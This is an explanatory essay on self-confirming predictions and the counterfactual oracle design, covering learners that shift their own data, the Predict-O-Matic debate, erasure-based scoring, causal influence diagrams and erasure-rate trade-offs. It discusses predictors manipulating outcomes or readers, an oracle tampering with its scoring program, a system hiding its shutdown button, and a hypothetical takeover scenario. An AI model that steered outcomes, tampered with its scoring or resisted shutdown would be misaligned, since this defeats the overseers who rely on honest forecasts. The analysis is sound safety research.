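An outside check may also be able to establish only that a predictor is stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) informally defines a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". It shows that a predictor is approximately stable if it passes a suitable set of calibration tests on the outcomes it induces. The newspaper would pass such tests whether it printed 90% or 10%.

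### Learners that changed their own data

A training method can reward a predictor for its influence even when nothing in the loss function suggests it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small environments to test when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it.

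In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step and reduces the error on the next.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Training counts only the current round's reward, so a learner that responds only to that reward should always defect.

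Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and a program periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left the loss and reward unchanged. With large populations and frequent replacement, many learners made the distorted prediction or cooperated with their future selves. This behavior worsened a learner's results at first but had improved them by the time the program compared learners.

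That explanation can't be complete, because the effect also appeared when the program compared learners after every single step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate a second mechanism with five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. It earns half a point, so the program copies it over another learner. On the next round, the copy also earns half a point because its environment still reflects the earlier cooperation, while the original loses half a point because of its own earlier defection. The program then overwrites the original with its copy, and defection fails to take over. Selection was affected by a correlation between a learner's current behavior and the situation its past behavior created.

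A learner can make this mistake even without selection among learners. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. In those runs it usually cooperated after cooperating on the previous move, so it credited the current move with rewards that the previous one had earned. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and under others the learner always came to defect.

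Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its actions. With swapping, learners behaved nearly normally in both tests, and the Q-learning failures disappeared. The main exception was a population of ten learners with replacement at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

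Context swapping failed in a more realistic environment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Across 20 trials, population-based training helped the recommenders become accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best behavior in one was no longer the best in another.

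These environments are tiny, and the researchers put the loophole where a learner could easily find it. The results show that a short-sighted loss function doesn't guarantee a short-sighted learner, but not how often a large forecasting system would find such a loophole in its readers' behavior. In the news simulation, population-based training increased the shift only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and less accurate ones caused less shift than the ordinary learners did. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a test on an early, inaccurate version of a system could miss the problem.

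These tests all concern influence on later data, but in the bank run the forecast changes the outcome used to score it, and a short-sighted reward doesn't help with that. Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they earned high rewards, whatever the reason. Training a newspaper's AI this way would reinforce the announcement of a panic, even if the reward put no weight on future questions. A publisher that ran several forecasting models and kept the one with the best public record would be doing the same kind of selection by hand.

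### Would a supervised predictor come to steer?

In ordinary supervised learning, then, the update gives a predictor no credit for its influence. In 2019, people disagreed about whether a very capable predictor trained this way would still learn to steer events. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, had written a story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic, whose makers argue over whether it will start manipulating the world. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default the machine wouldn't, and offered $100 for a clear account of how it could go wrong.

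He argued that machine-learning systems treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine might learn that something called the Predict-O-Matic is usually right, but nothing would lead it to connect that fact with the answer it is now computing. Looking for a self-confirming answer would be an extra step, which a predictor that only maps data to forecasts doesn't have. A stock analyst might take that step by checking how a column will move the market and rewriting it so that it stays true.

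Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, thought training would create the connection anyway, because machine learning favors simple models. A model that predicts a world containing itself needs both machinery for making predictions and a description of that machinery, and using the same parts for both is simpler than storing the information twice.

John_Maxwell replied that a program's own code isn't part of the data it compresses. A file compressor would have to encode its own source code just as it would any other file. Hubinger answered that the simplicity of the trained model is what matters. In a language model such as GPT-2, the trained weights determine nearly everything about how it predicts, so the duplication would be real. The two didn't reach agreement. John_Maxwell accepted that a model's own predictions might be unusually easy for it to predict, but not that it would therefore recognize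 itself as an entity.

Neither side had experimental evidence. Hubinger plausibly explains how a model could work out its own answer with little computation while predicting the world, but not why it would prefer one self-confirming answer to another. That preference made the score maximizer in the bank run harmful.

Lukas Finnveden suggested a possible reason. If the machine's predictions affect the outcomes it is trained on, a version that happens to find self-confirming answers will be right more often, and training will keep it. Finnveden and John_Maxwell had different kinds of training in mind. John_Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. Finnveden meant a machine that makes live predictions and learns from what follows, which John_Maxwell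 considered closer to reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that a developer could easily train a machine this way while believing it was supervised learning.

Finnveden was most confident about an algorithm that makes random changes and keeps what works, and such an algorithm responds to both terms of the slope. He was less sure about gradient descent, because it holds the data constant while computing each update. The results on repeated gradient descent support his caution, since live training of this kind leads towards stable forecasts but gives no extra reward for the predictable ones.

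Demski worried more about the combination of a predictor and its users than about an algorithm that searches for fixed points. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behavior becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and it increasingly makes the predictions that work best as suggestions. This process finds self-confirming answers even though nobody designed it to. If the machine also learns to anticipate the process, it may give those answers immediately.

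In a model from the same discussion, a predictor names one of two outcomes, A or B, at random, in proportion to how often it has seen each so far, and assumes that its answers have no effect. If it names A, A happens 99% of the time. If it names B, B always happens. When it names B with frequency x, B occurs with frequency x + 0.01(1 − x), which is slightly higher than x unless x is already 1. The predictor therefore ends up naming B every time. If each retraining simply copied the latest frequency, it would take about 69 rounds to go from never naming B to naming it half the time. The predictor here drifts toward the more predictable outcome, as a score maximizer would, even though nothing in the system rewards predictability.

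### Prophecies without a self-model

Some proposals try to prevent self-confirming predictions by building a predictor that has no concept of itself. But such a predictor may still have information about other predictors. Suppose machine A has no record of its own existence, but has information that machine B is nearly always right and that an important official is about to ask B for a forecast and act on it. A makes its own forecast by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible.

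A story in which B turns out wrong is implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match the events. The official then acts differently, so A has to change the events too. The revisions stop when B's forecast matches the events that follow from the official's response to it, which makes the forecast a fixed point. A search that keeps many drafts and discards the inconsistent ones would also end at a fixed point. The argument isn't conclusive, because a method that makes small local revisions could get stuck before it reaches a consistent story. But it does show at least one way that a predictor without self-knowledge could still reach a fixed point.

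A cruder belief can also confirm itself. Suppose the predictor believes that "the metal box on the desk", which is in fact itself, always picks whichever self-confirming answer leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer depends on how carefully the owner protects the records, which depends on what the box announces. The predictor calculates that the box would announce the lowest self-confirming probability, because people who distrust digital storage buy more paper. It reports that number, and the number is correct. The predictor didn't need to simulate itself in detail, because holding the simple belief made it true. The least likely part of the example is that the predictor would come to have this belief about paperclips, which the example doesn't explain.

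One suggested remedy is to ask the model what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast and those of every other powerful predictor. The correct answer then doesn't depend on how people react to the forecast. But this relies on the model to answer the hypothetical question as asked, which its training may not have taught it to do.

### Is careful credit assignment enough?

Many of these worries depend on a prediction's consequences feeding back into training. A developer can prevent this by ensuring that nobody reads the forecasts used for training until their questions have resolved, which is the central idea of the counterfactual oracle.

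The objection is that a superhuman model could infer that self-confirming predictions exist even if it never saw one in training. In an extreme version, a model asked to complete a piece of text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has already taken over the world, studied the model's weights, and filled the world with completions designed to corrupt it. Those completions would then be so common that the model assigns one of them the highest probability. The model outputs that completion, is corrupted by reading it, and carries out the takeover it had predicted.

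The reply is that this is far-fetched, and that anyone worried about AI should prefer a danger like this one to the more convincing dangers of goal-directed agents. That seems right as a comparison between two kinds of system. The scenario requires a model that gives serious weight to a bizarre hypothesis and is then vulnerable to text it wrote itself.

A milder form of the objection doesn't assume a hostile AI. Careful credit assignment controls which behavior training reinforces, but it doesn't determine what a model will do with a kind of question that its training never included. A model might learn only from forecasts that nobody read and then realize that depositors will read its next one. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if reported, and the model hasn't been trained to choose among them.

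## How a counterfactual oracle is scored and trained

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design gives such a model a definite task, even when depositors will read its answer. The oracle commits to an answer before anyone knows whether it will be read, and it can earn a reward only if nobody reads the answer. Any forecast that depositors see is therefore the oracle's prediction of what would happen if they hadn't seen it.

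### One episode

Suppose that on Monday a newspaper asks the oracle how likely the bank is to suffer a run by Friday. The oracle writes its answer to a sealed store, and a random device then triggers an erasure event, written E, with some small probability. If E occurs, a machine hides the answer from everyone. On Friday, a program compares the stored answer with what happened at the bank and gives the oracle its score.

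Most of the time, the draw doesn't produce an erasure. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the newspaper opens the answer, so any effect the forecast has on depositors comes too late to change the reward. An ordinary oracle, by contrast, is rewarded for accuracy on answers that people have read.

Each question is a separate episode, and the oracle should maximize only the reward in the current one. If it also tried to maximize next week's score, it could use this week's printed forecast to make next week's question easier. Erasure alone doesn't prevent this, so the design relies on training to produce an oracle that ignores later episodes. Krueger and colleagues' tests on learners showed that rewarding only the current episode doesn't guarantee such an oracle.

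### Why the readers drop out of the calculation

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and S(F, o) the score. Let I_E equal 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Without an erasure, the reward is zero whatever the oracle answered, so the expected reward is

𝔼[R] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E],

where 𝔼 stands for expected value and the bar means "given that". If the score is −(F − o)², the second factor splits into two parts:

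𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)².

The same split explained why an ordinary oracle might forecast zero profit for a healthy company. In an erased episode, the company's owner hasn't read the forecast, so F doesn't depend on o, and the variance is the same whatever the oracle writes. Only the last term responds to the answer, and the score is highest when

o = 𝔼[F | E].

The oracle scores best by reporting the expected outcome given that nobody reads its answer. If the company would make $100,000 on average without a forecast, the oracle reports $100,000. A forecast of zero would score badly, because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases the owner carries on as before.

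Any proper scoring rule can replace squared error. Such rules reward honest reports as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome, and that condition holds in every scored episode. If the question asks for probabilities, the oracle reports the probabilities given E.

The chance of an erasure, P(E), multiplies the expected score of every possible answer by the same number, so lowering it from one in ten to one in a million doesn't change which answer ranks highest. A comment on *false thermodynamic miracles*, an earlier LessWrong post, makes the same point about any AI whose reward is constant unless some very unlikely event happens. Such an AI acts as if the event will happen, because its actions don't affect its reward otherwise.

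The oracle can act this way even if it correctly predicts that the newspaper will almost certainly print its answer. In the discussion of *an oracle standard trick*, a LessWrong post that recommended this kind of precaution for oracles by default, one reader worried that a mistaken belief about being read could make the oracle less accurate on other matters. The reply was that the oracle has no inaccurate beliefs. Its answer just can't improve its score when people read it.

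### The unread bank

The bank's reaction function doesn't cover a week in which the newspaper publishes nothing. Suppose the chance of a run in such a week is 20%. The table compares the expected quadratic scores of an ordinary oracle, whose forecast depositors have read, and a counterfactual oracle in an erased episode.

| Reported probability of a run | Ordinary oracle | Counterfactual oracle, given erasure |
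|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.838 | 0.600 |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.660 |
| 20% | 0.730 | 0.680 |
| 60% | 0.520 | 0.360 |
| 90% | 0.820 | −0.300 |
| 100% | 0.892 | −0.600 |

The counterfactual oracle scores best by reporting a 20% chance of panic. Reporting 100%, the ordinary oracle's best forecast, gives it the worst score. This is because it is scored only when nobody has seen its forecast, so the forecast can't cause a panic. Being self-confirming gives the three self-confirming forecasts no advantage in the last column.

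Erasure also removes the drift caused by retraining. In erased weeks, a run happens about 20% of the time whatever the model predicted, so if the newspaper refits its model only to outcomes from those weeks, the forecast ends at 20% wherever it starts. The newspaper can keep the same learning procedure and change only which data it uses.

The 20% forecast isn't self-confirming, so it is slightly wrong once the newspaper prints it. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world for anyone who has read it.

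### What the draw has to guarantee

The derivation treats P(E) as a constant, so the oracle's answer must not affect its own chance of erasure. Well-meaning editors could easily break this rule. Suppose they always erase a forecast of 50% or more, because it might frighten people, and erase other forecasts one time in a hundred. An honest report of 20% has an expected score of 0.68 if erased, so its expected reward is 0.68 × 0.01 = 0.0068. A report of 50% scores only 0.50 if erased, but the editors always erase it, so its expected reward is 0.50. An oracle that maximizes expected reward would therefore report 50% instead of 20%.

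A score that is never positive, such as −(F − o)², reverses the incentive. An erasure can then only lose the oracle points, so the oracle would prefer whatever answer the editors were most likely to print. Selective withholding also makes a missing forecast informative. If depositors know that the newspaper holds back alarming forecasts, a missing forecast will alarm them. If forecasts are withheld at random, a missing one carries no information about the bank.

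The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knew that the newspaper would print its answer, it would expect a reward of zero whatever it said, and would have no reason to prefer 20% to 90% or to nonsense. It could then answer carefully only when nobody would read the answer. An ideal reward-maximizer has this problem only if it can rule out an erasure. A clue that lowers the chance of erasure from 1% to 0.1% does not change the best answer, provided that the clue carries no other information about the outcome.

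A trained system needs more protection than an ideal one because it can learn to behave differently in situations that never affected its training. If a newspaper erased forecasts only on Sundays, training would directly shape only the oracle's Sunday answers, and its weekday answers would depend on how that training generalized. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the benefit of choosing the training cases at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't detect any difference between the cases it trains on and the cases in which people use its answers.

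Erased answers must stay unread, though a small leak does limited damage in the bank example. If one supposedly erased forecast in ten reached the depositors and still counted towards the score, the best report would fall from 20% to about 17.2%, because a lower forecast makes the outcome a little easier to predict. If one in a hundred did, the best report would be about 19.7%.

A very small P(E) leaves the ideal answer unchanged only if the reward for a published answer is exactly zero and stays zero. In an erased episode, an honest report of 20% beats an announcement of certain panic by 1.28 points. If the chance of an erasure is one in a thousand, that advantage shrinks to about 0.0013 points in expectation. Announcing a panic would then be the better choice if it had even a 0.2% chance of earning the oracle a point after publication, perhaps because an engineer later rewarded it for having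 been right. This is a good reason to shut the oracle down before anyone reads its answer.

### Erasure as ordinary training

Dai restates the design's rewards and erasures in familiar machine-learning terms. An erasure means that the developer has selected the current episode for training. The training is supervised, so each update compares the oracle's stored answer with an independently produced label, which is the record of what happened. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so that the oracle can adjust as the world changes.

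People may look at the question during an erased episode, and may need to, since somebody has to find out what happened at the bank. But the oracle's answer must not influence the label they produce. Supervised learning normally meets this condition because the labels usually exist before the model makes its prediction. Meeting it takes deliberate effort when the questions are about the future and the model is already in use.

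Training of this kind is a form of consequence-invariant training, in which no update or selection of the model depends on the effects of its deployed predictions. Selecting the oracle whose published predictions were most accurate would violate this condition, even if every candidate was trained only on erased episodes.

Dai first argued that the oracle can't manipulate the score if only a simple, secure program reads the erased answer. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the program is a physical system, which the oracle can in principle affect. He added that making the program hard to tamper with would bring back the old problem of containing a hostile machine. Dai replied that far less can go wrong when a program stores a number and measures its distance from a label than when people read the answer first. Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't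 favor tampering anyway, so the main question was what sort of model the training would produce.

Dai came to accept that this reply shifts the difficulty without removing it. A model that optimizes for accuracy and one that optimizes for a low computed loss behave identically as long as neither tampers with anything, so nobody can tell them apart from their training records. Even the first model might try to change what happens at the bank if it found a way out of the sealed store. The design needs a model that minimizes its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Erasure ensures that training never rewards influence, but nobody in the exchange claimed to have settled whether the trained model would then be indifferent to influence.

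### Cutting the path from answer to reward

A causal diagram leads to the same result as the algebra. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the design as nodes connected by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing influences another. One node is the oracle's answer, which is a decision, another is the reward, and between them is the state of the world, such as the bank's condition on Friday.

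The diagram for an ordinary oracle has an arrow from the answer to the world, because people read the answer, and another from the world to the reward, because the score depends on what happened. A third arrow runs directly from the answer to the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a counterfactual version that uses a biased coin. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

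| Situation | Answer → world | World → reward | Answer → reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | present | present | present |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | present | cut | cut |
| Counterfactual oracle, nobody reads the answer | cut | present | present |

Only the ordinary oracle has an unbroken path from its answer through the world to its reward. Everitt and colleagues write that the counterfactual oracle lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to. One of the paper's theorems shows that an agent can benefit from a change in some part of the world only if a chain of forward arrows in the diagram runs from that part to its reward. No such chain exists when people read the counterfactual oracle's answer, so the oracle gains nothing from a changed world. If nobody reads the answer, a more predictable bank would still improve the oracle's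 score, but the answer can't make the bank more predictable.

That wording separates incentive from ability. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) later combined them as an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can influence its reward through some variable. By that definition, an ordinary oracle can have an incentive to control the world, but a counterfactual oracle has none, whether its prediction is hidden or shown.

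*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) models the oracle without the coin. Its diagram contains two copies of the world: the actual one, in which people read the answer, and a counterfactual one, in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world, and the answer influences only the actual one, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The diagram shows what the finished oracle should optimize, and the coin is a way of training it to do so. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues expect the same two-world approach to help with incentive problems in many other settings.

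These diagrams are most useful for checking a proposed design, because a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numerical values are. Finding a path shows much less, since the influence might be tiny. The check also depends on the diagram being accurate. If an employee glimpses the erased answers, for example, those answers can affect events through a path the diagram omits. Once developers freeze and deploy an oracle, it receives no reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that it still acts as if it were optimizing its training reward, but Dai and the commenters were unsure of this.

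### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the training procedure on a small made-up problem in which the oracle predicts the profit of each of 26 companies, numbered from 1 to 26. The oracle is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. If nobody reads the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do read it, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a higher forecast helps the company.

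The network learned only from erased episodes. During training, its error went to zero on unread answers but not on read ones.

Once trained, the oracle predicts the unread profit, u. A company whose owners read that prediction makes 0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u, so the prediction is too low by 0.3u. The squared error is 0.09u², and the average of u² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5. The second error, the mean squared error on read answers, should therefore settle near 19.1, however long training continues.

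For a company worth 6, the oracle predicts 6. If people read the forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would be 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An ordinary oracle that kept retraining on published results would converge to 10.5, with each round removing 40% of the remaining gap. The counterfactual oracle is never trained on the 7.8 and keeps predicting 6.

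The experiment confirms that a network can learn from erased episodes to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, even though a different rule governs the episodes that people read. It is a weak test of safety, because each company has only one self-confirming answer and no forecast makes the profits easier to predict than another. Even an oracle that maximized its score on read answers would have gained nothing by steering the outcome. The network also had no information about the companies' owners. A harder test would include a bank with several self-confirming forecasts and a predictor that can model how depositors will react.

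### More answers from one erasure

In an erased episode, people have to do without the answer and wait for the outcome, so it makes sense to ask several questions at once. The newspaper might ask about twenty banks and use a single draw to decide whether the program erases all the answers or none. If it erases them, the program scores all twenty and adds up the scores. None of the outcomes depends on any of the answers, so the oracle maximizes the total by giving its best answer to each question separately.

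A separate draw for each bank would not be safe. The device might erase the forecast for one bank while the newspaper printed the forecast for its main rival. A printed warning about the rival could frighten depositors at both banks, which would affect the outcome used to score the erased forecast. The oracle could then improve its score by choosing its answer about the rival to influence that outcome. A single draw therefore has to hide every answer that could influence any scored outcome. Separate oracles working at the same time raise a similar problem.

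An expected value can be a poor guide on its own. A company with an even chance of making nothing or $200,000 has an expected profit of $100,000, which it will never report. An alternative is to ask the oracle for the most likely value and its probability. This shows how confident the oracle is, and a simple program can still score the answer, which would be hard with an essay.

The scoring rule needs care because the oracle now chooses which value to name. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of a loss, a 50% chance of a modest profit and a 30% chance of a large one. Under the Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the named result occurs and 0 otherwise, naming the modest profit at 50% has an expected score of −0.25. Naming the loss at 20% scores better, at −0.16. The oracle would score best by naming an absurd result, such as a profit of a trillion dollars, and giving it a probability of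 zero, which would be accurate but useless.

Adding one point whenever the named value occurs solves this. The oracle then gets 2p − p² if it named the right value and −p² if it didn't. When the named value has a true probability of q, the expected score is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The oracle does best by reporting p = q, which gives it q², so it should name the value with the largest q. In the example, the modest profit at 50% now scores 0.25, the large profit at 30% scores 0.09, and the trillion dollars scores nothing. This bonus for likelier values is harmless, unlike the bonus for bank runs, because the oracle can't make the value it names more likely when nobody has read the answer. A short format also leaves less room for a hidden message, which is the idea behind Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle.

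### A predictor without a reward

Many predictors, including language models in their basic form, just continue a sequence, and describing them as working for a reward is a stretch. Christiano asked whether the counterfactual design could work without a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) answered that it could.

In this version, the predictor sees a history h of past observations and its own past predictions, and it predicts the next observation, x. Sometimes the system erases the prediction before anyone sees it and adds a special message, e, to the history. The predictor must always give the best prediction of the x that would follow h and e, even when no erasure happens. It learns what tends to follow e from the times when predictions were erased.

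The condition that made the reward version work reappears as a statement about probabilities. For any two predictions p and p′,

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′).

If an erasure happens and no information leaks out, the content of the prediction does not affect what happens next. A predictor that has no explicit erasure message but does have a causal model of the world could instead work out what would follow if an erasure happened. This depends much more on the model's accuracy, because the model has to be right about a situation that the predictor may never have observed.

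Armstrong favors counterfactual oracles partly because people can tell what their answers mean: each one describes what would have been observed if nobody had seen the prediction. By contrast, a self-confirming prediction is the solution to a kind of equation, and people can't say in advance what that solution will be unless they understand the world very well.

The developer can also use the message to look for manipulation. The same predictor can make one forecast with e and another without it, and a large difference suggests that the forecast strongly affects the outcome. For the company worth 6, the forecasts would be 6 with e and 10.5 without it. For the bank, the forecast with e is 20%, but the one without it could be 10%, 60% or 90%, so the difference could be 10, 40 or 70 percentage points, depending on which self-confirming answer the predictor found.

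A difference of zero wouldn't show that the forecast is harmless either. In the traffic example, announcements can move the chance of a jam anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the self-confirming forecast is 50%. If the chance without any announcement were also 50%, the two forecasts would be identical. Reading both forecasts also has a practical drawback, because anyone who reads the one made without e is consulting an ordinary oracle. It would be safer for a program to compare the two and raise a flag if they are far apart.

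Armstrong also extends the idea to AI systems that take actions. Suppose that people can press a button to switch a system off, and that its designers don't want it to encourage or prevent this. Let b stand for whether someone presses the button, and let â be a default action, such as doing nothing. The system picks the action a that maximizes

Σ P(b | â) · 𝔼[S | b, a],

where the sum runs over the possible values of b. The first factor always uses the default action. If people would press the button 5% of the time when the system does nothing, the system evaluates every plan as if that chance were 5%, including a plan to hide the button. Hiding it therefore gains nothing by making a press less likely. The calculation requires that whatever could happen to the button under the default action could also happen under any other action, since otherwise the expected score in the second factor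 has no meaning. The oracle is the special case in which b is people reading the prediction and the prediction has no other way to affect the outcome.

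## Getting enough scored answers

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, so training it takes many questions. If a random device erases 1% of the answers, collecting 10,000 scored ones takes about a million questions. The oracle learns nothing from the other 990,000 answers, which people read, and 10,000 askers never get the answer they wanted. The experiment with 26 companies doesn't show the total number of questions needed, because Armstrong and O'Rourke plot the oracle's error only against the number of erased episodes.

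### What the random draw buys

In return, the developer gets a check on the answers that people do read. If erasure randomly selects the training episodes, as Dai put it, the scored answers are a fair sample of all the answers. Their average error shows how well the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, including on questions whose answers people did read. Each score is also a fresh test, because the oracle answers before it trains on the outcome.

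The oracle therefore only has to generalize from questions whose answers go unread to questions in the same stream whose answers are read, which is a smaller gap than usual. A model trained in a laboratory and then released may face questions that differ from its training questions in ways nobody noticed. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the post that Dai quotes, Christiano describes the match between the oracle's two groups of questions as a formal guarantee.

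The guarantee is much better for averages than for rare failures. Suppose the erasure rate is 1% and the first 10,000 scored answers include no dangerous ones. The usual statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows for almost 300 among the 990,000 answers that people read. On average, people read 99 dangerous answers before the program scores one.

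Christiano expects the full procedure to be overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random-number generator to choose their training data. He values it as evidence that a very robust method with fairly low overhead exists for extreme cases.

The reward of zero for answers that people read probably needs to change in practice. A learning program that treated those zeros as real scores would receive 99 of them for each real score, and under a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², zero is the best possible score. The developer can avoid this by skipping the update for answers that people read.

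### Waiting for the event and losing the answer

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes forecasting questions from 72 websites. It produces about 2,047 questions a day, of which the researchers keep 500 to balance the subjects and remove near-duplicates. At that rate, collecting a million questions would take almost five and a half years.

An answer also can't be scored until its outcome is known. This delay hardly matters for forecasts of tomorrow's weather. But if an oracle that forecasts a year ahead develops a fault today, the first scores that reveal it will arrive a year from now, after people have read a year's worth of faulty answers.

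A person whose answer was erased can't just ask another oracle, because the new answer can change the outcome used to score the first. If the newspaper asks a second oracle the same question about the bank and depositors read its answer, the first oracle's forecast is scored in a week when depositors have seen a forecast. If the second oracle reports 20%, the true chance of a run in a week without a forecast, publishing that figure lowers the chance to 15.8% under the bank's reaction function, so the first oracle should report 15.8%. If the newspaper keeps asking identical oracles until one answer isn't erased, depositors always read the answer that all of them give. The best answer is then a self-confirming one, which erasure was supposed to prevent.

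A developer can score several forecasts of the same event. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, which yielded 3,965 scored forecasts from 1,028 events. An oracle could also forecast each event several times if a single draw covered all of that event's forecasts, as it must for questions about rival banks. For each erased event, the newspaper would gain about four scores and lose about four forecasts.

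Extra attempts at the same question are an easier way to get more scored answers. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on eight attempts at each question. An oracle could likewise write seven more answers in an erased episode, with no further loss to the asker. All eight would be scored against the same outcome, though, so they wouldn't average out the luck in it.

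### How often to erase

A rough calculation shows what the erasure rate, r, should depend on. Suppose that the oracle will face n questions, that each lost answer costs L, and that after k scored answers the oracle's remaining errors cost c/k for each answer people read. (Squared error often falls at about this rate when a simple model learns from independent examples.) Since k is about rn, the total cost is roughly

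rnL + c/r,

which is lowest when r = √(c/(nL)). With a million questions and c = 100L, the best rate is 1%, and the total cost equals 20,000 lost answers. A rate of 0.1% or 10% would cost about five times as much.

If losing an answer does four times as much harm and nothing else changes, the best rate halves. But higher stakes usually make wrong answers more harmful too, and if c and L rise by the same factor, the best rate doesn't change. So high stakes justify a lower rate only if they make having no answer worse relative to having a wrong one.

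The developer can also change the rate over time. An untrained oracle's answers are of little use and might be harmful, so the developer can erase all of them at first and let people read some once the errors have fallen. The rate should never reach zero, because the world keeps changing. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it adjusts to such a change.

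Pandemic warnings are a harder case. If 1% of answers are hidden so they can be scored, the expected loss from possibly hiding a warning that would prevent $1 billion of damage is $10 million. A health agency would be tempted to exempt such questions. The rate may depend on the question, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer. But with an exemption, the oracle would never be scored on a pandemic question and could tell from the question that it wouldn't be.

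A compromise is to erase these answers one time in 10,000 and count each score 100 times as heavily as an ordinary one. The extra weight keeps the averages right, but 10,000 pandemic questions would produce only about one scored answer, so the agency would rely mostly on what the oracle had learned from other subjects.

### Which questions can be scored

Armstrong and O'Rourke require questions precise enough for an automatic system to measure the outcome, such as a company's stock price in three months, from a source chosen in advance. The outcome must also still occur when the oracle's answer is hidden. In their example, the oracle predicts whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden.

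Suppose a hospital gives a new drug only when the oracle predicts success. In an erased episode nobody sees the prediction, so nobody gets the drug and there is no outcome to score the prediction against. To get a score, the hospital would have to commit in advance to giving the drug in every erased case, including those where the sealed answer predicts harm. Each erased case would then be a small clinical trial, with the same costs and ethical limits.

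This rules out many of the questions people would most like to ask. A government can't build one dam in a hundred without advice just to score a forecast about dams. A program can't score an explanation of why a war began if no record will ever settle the matter, and it can't score a long plan by its distance from a known answer. Forecasts about the 2050s could in principle be scored, but not in time to be useful for training now.

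Even when questions come from ordinary news, many are unusable. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with about 248,000 articles, had a language model write three questions from each, and kept about 52,000 of the resulting 745,000. Some cuts were design choices, such as keeping only one question per article. But 60% of the candidates failed a basic validity check, most often because the article didn't settle the answer unambiguously.

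Scoring answers too early can also bias the oracle. Suppose the oracle predicts whether each of several banks will fail by the end of next year. If the program scores whatever has resolved by June, it scores only the banks that have already failed, and the oracle learns that banks always fail. The program has to wait for the date fixed in the question, even when some outcomes are known sooner.

### Training on questions already settled

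Chandak and colleagues consider waiting for events too slow for training. Like most developers of forecasting models, they use questions about events that have already happened. A language model has no direct knowledge of events after its training data ends, so the developer can ask about one of those events as though it were still in the future, supply only news from before it happened, and score the answer at once. Every question then produces a score, and no answers have to be withheld from users.

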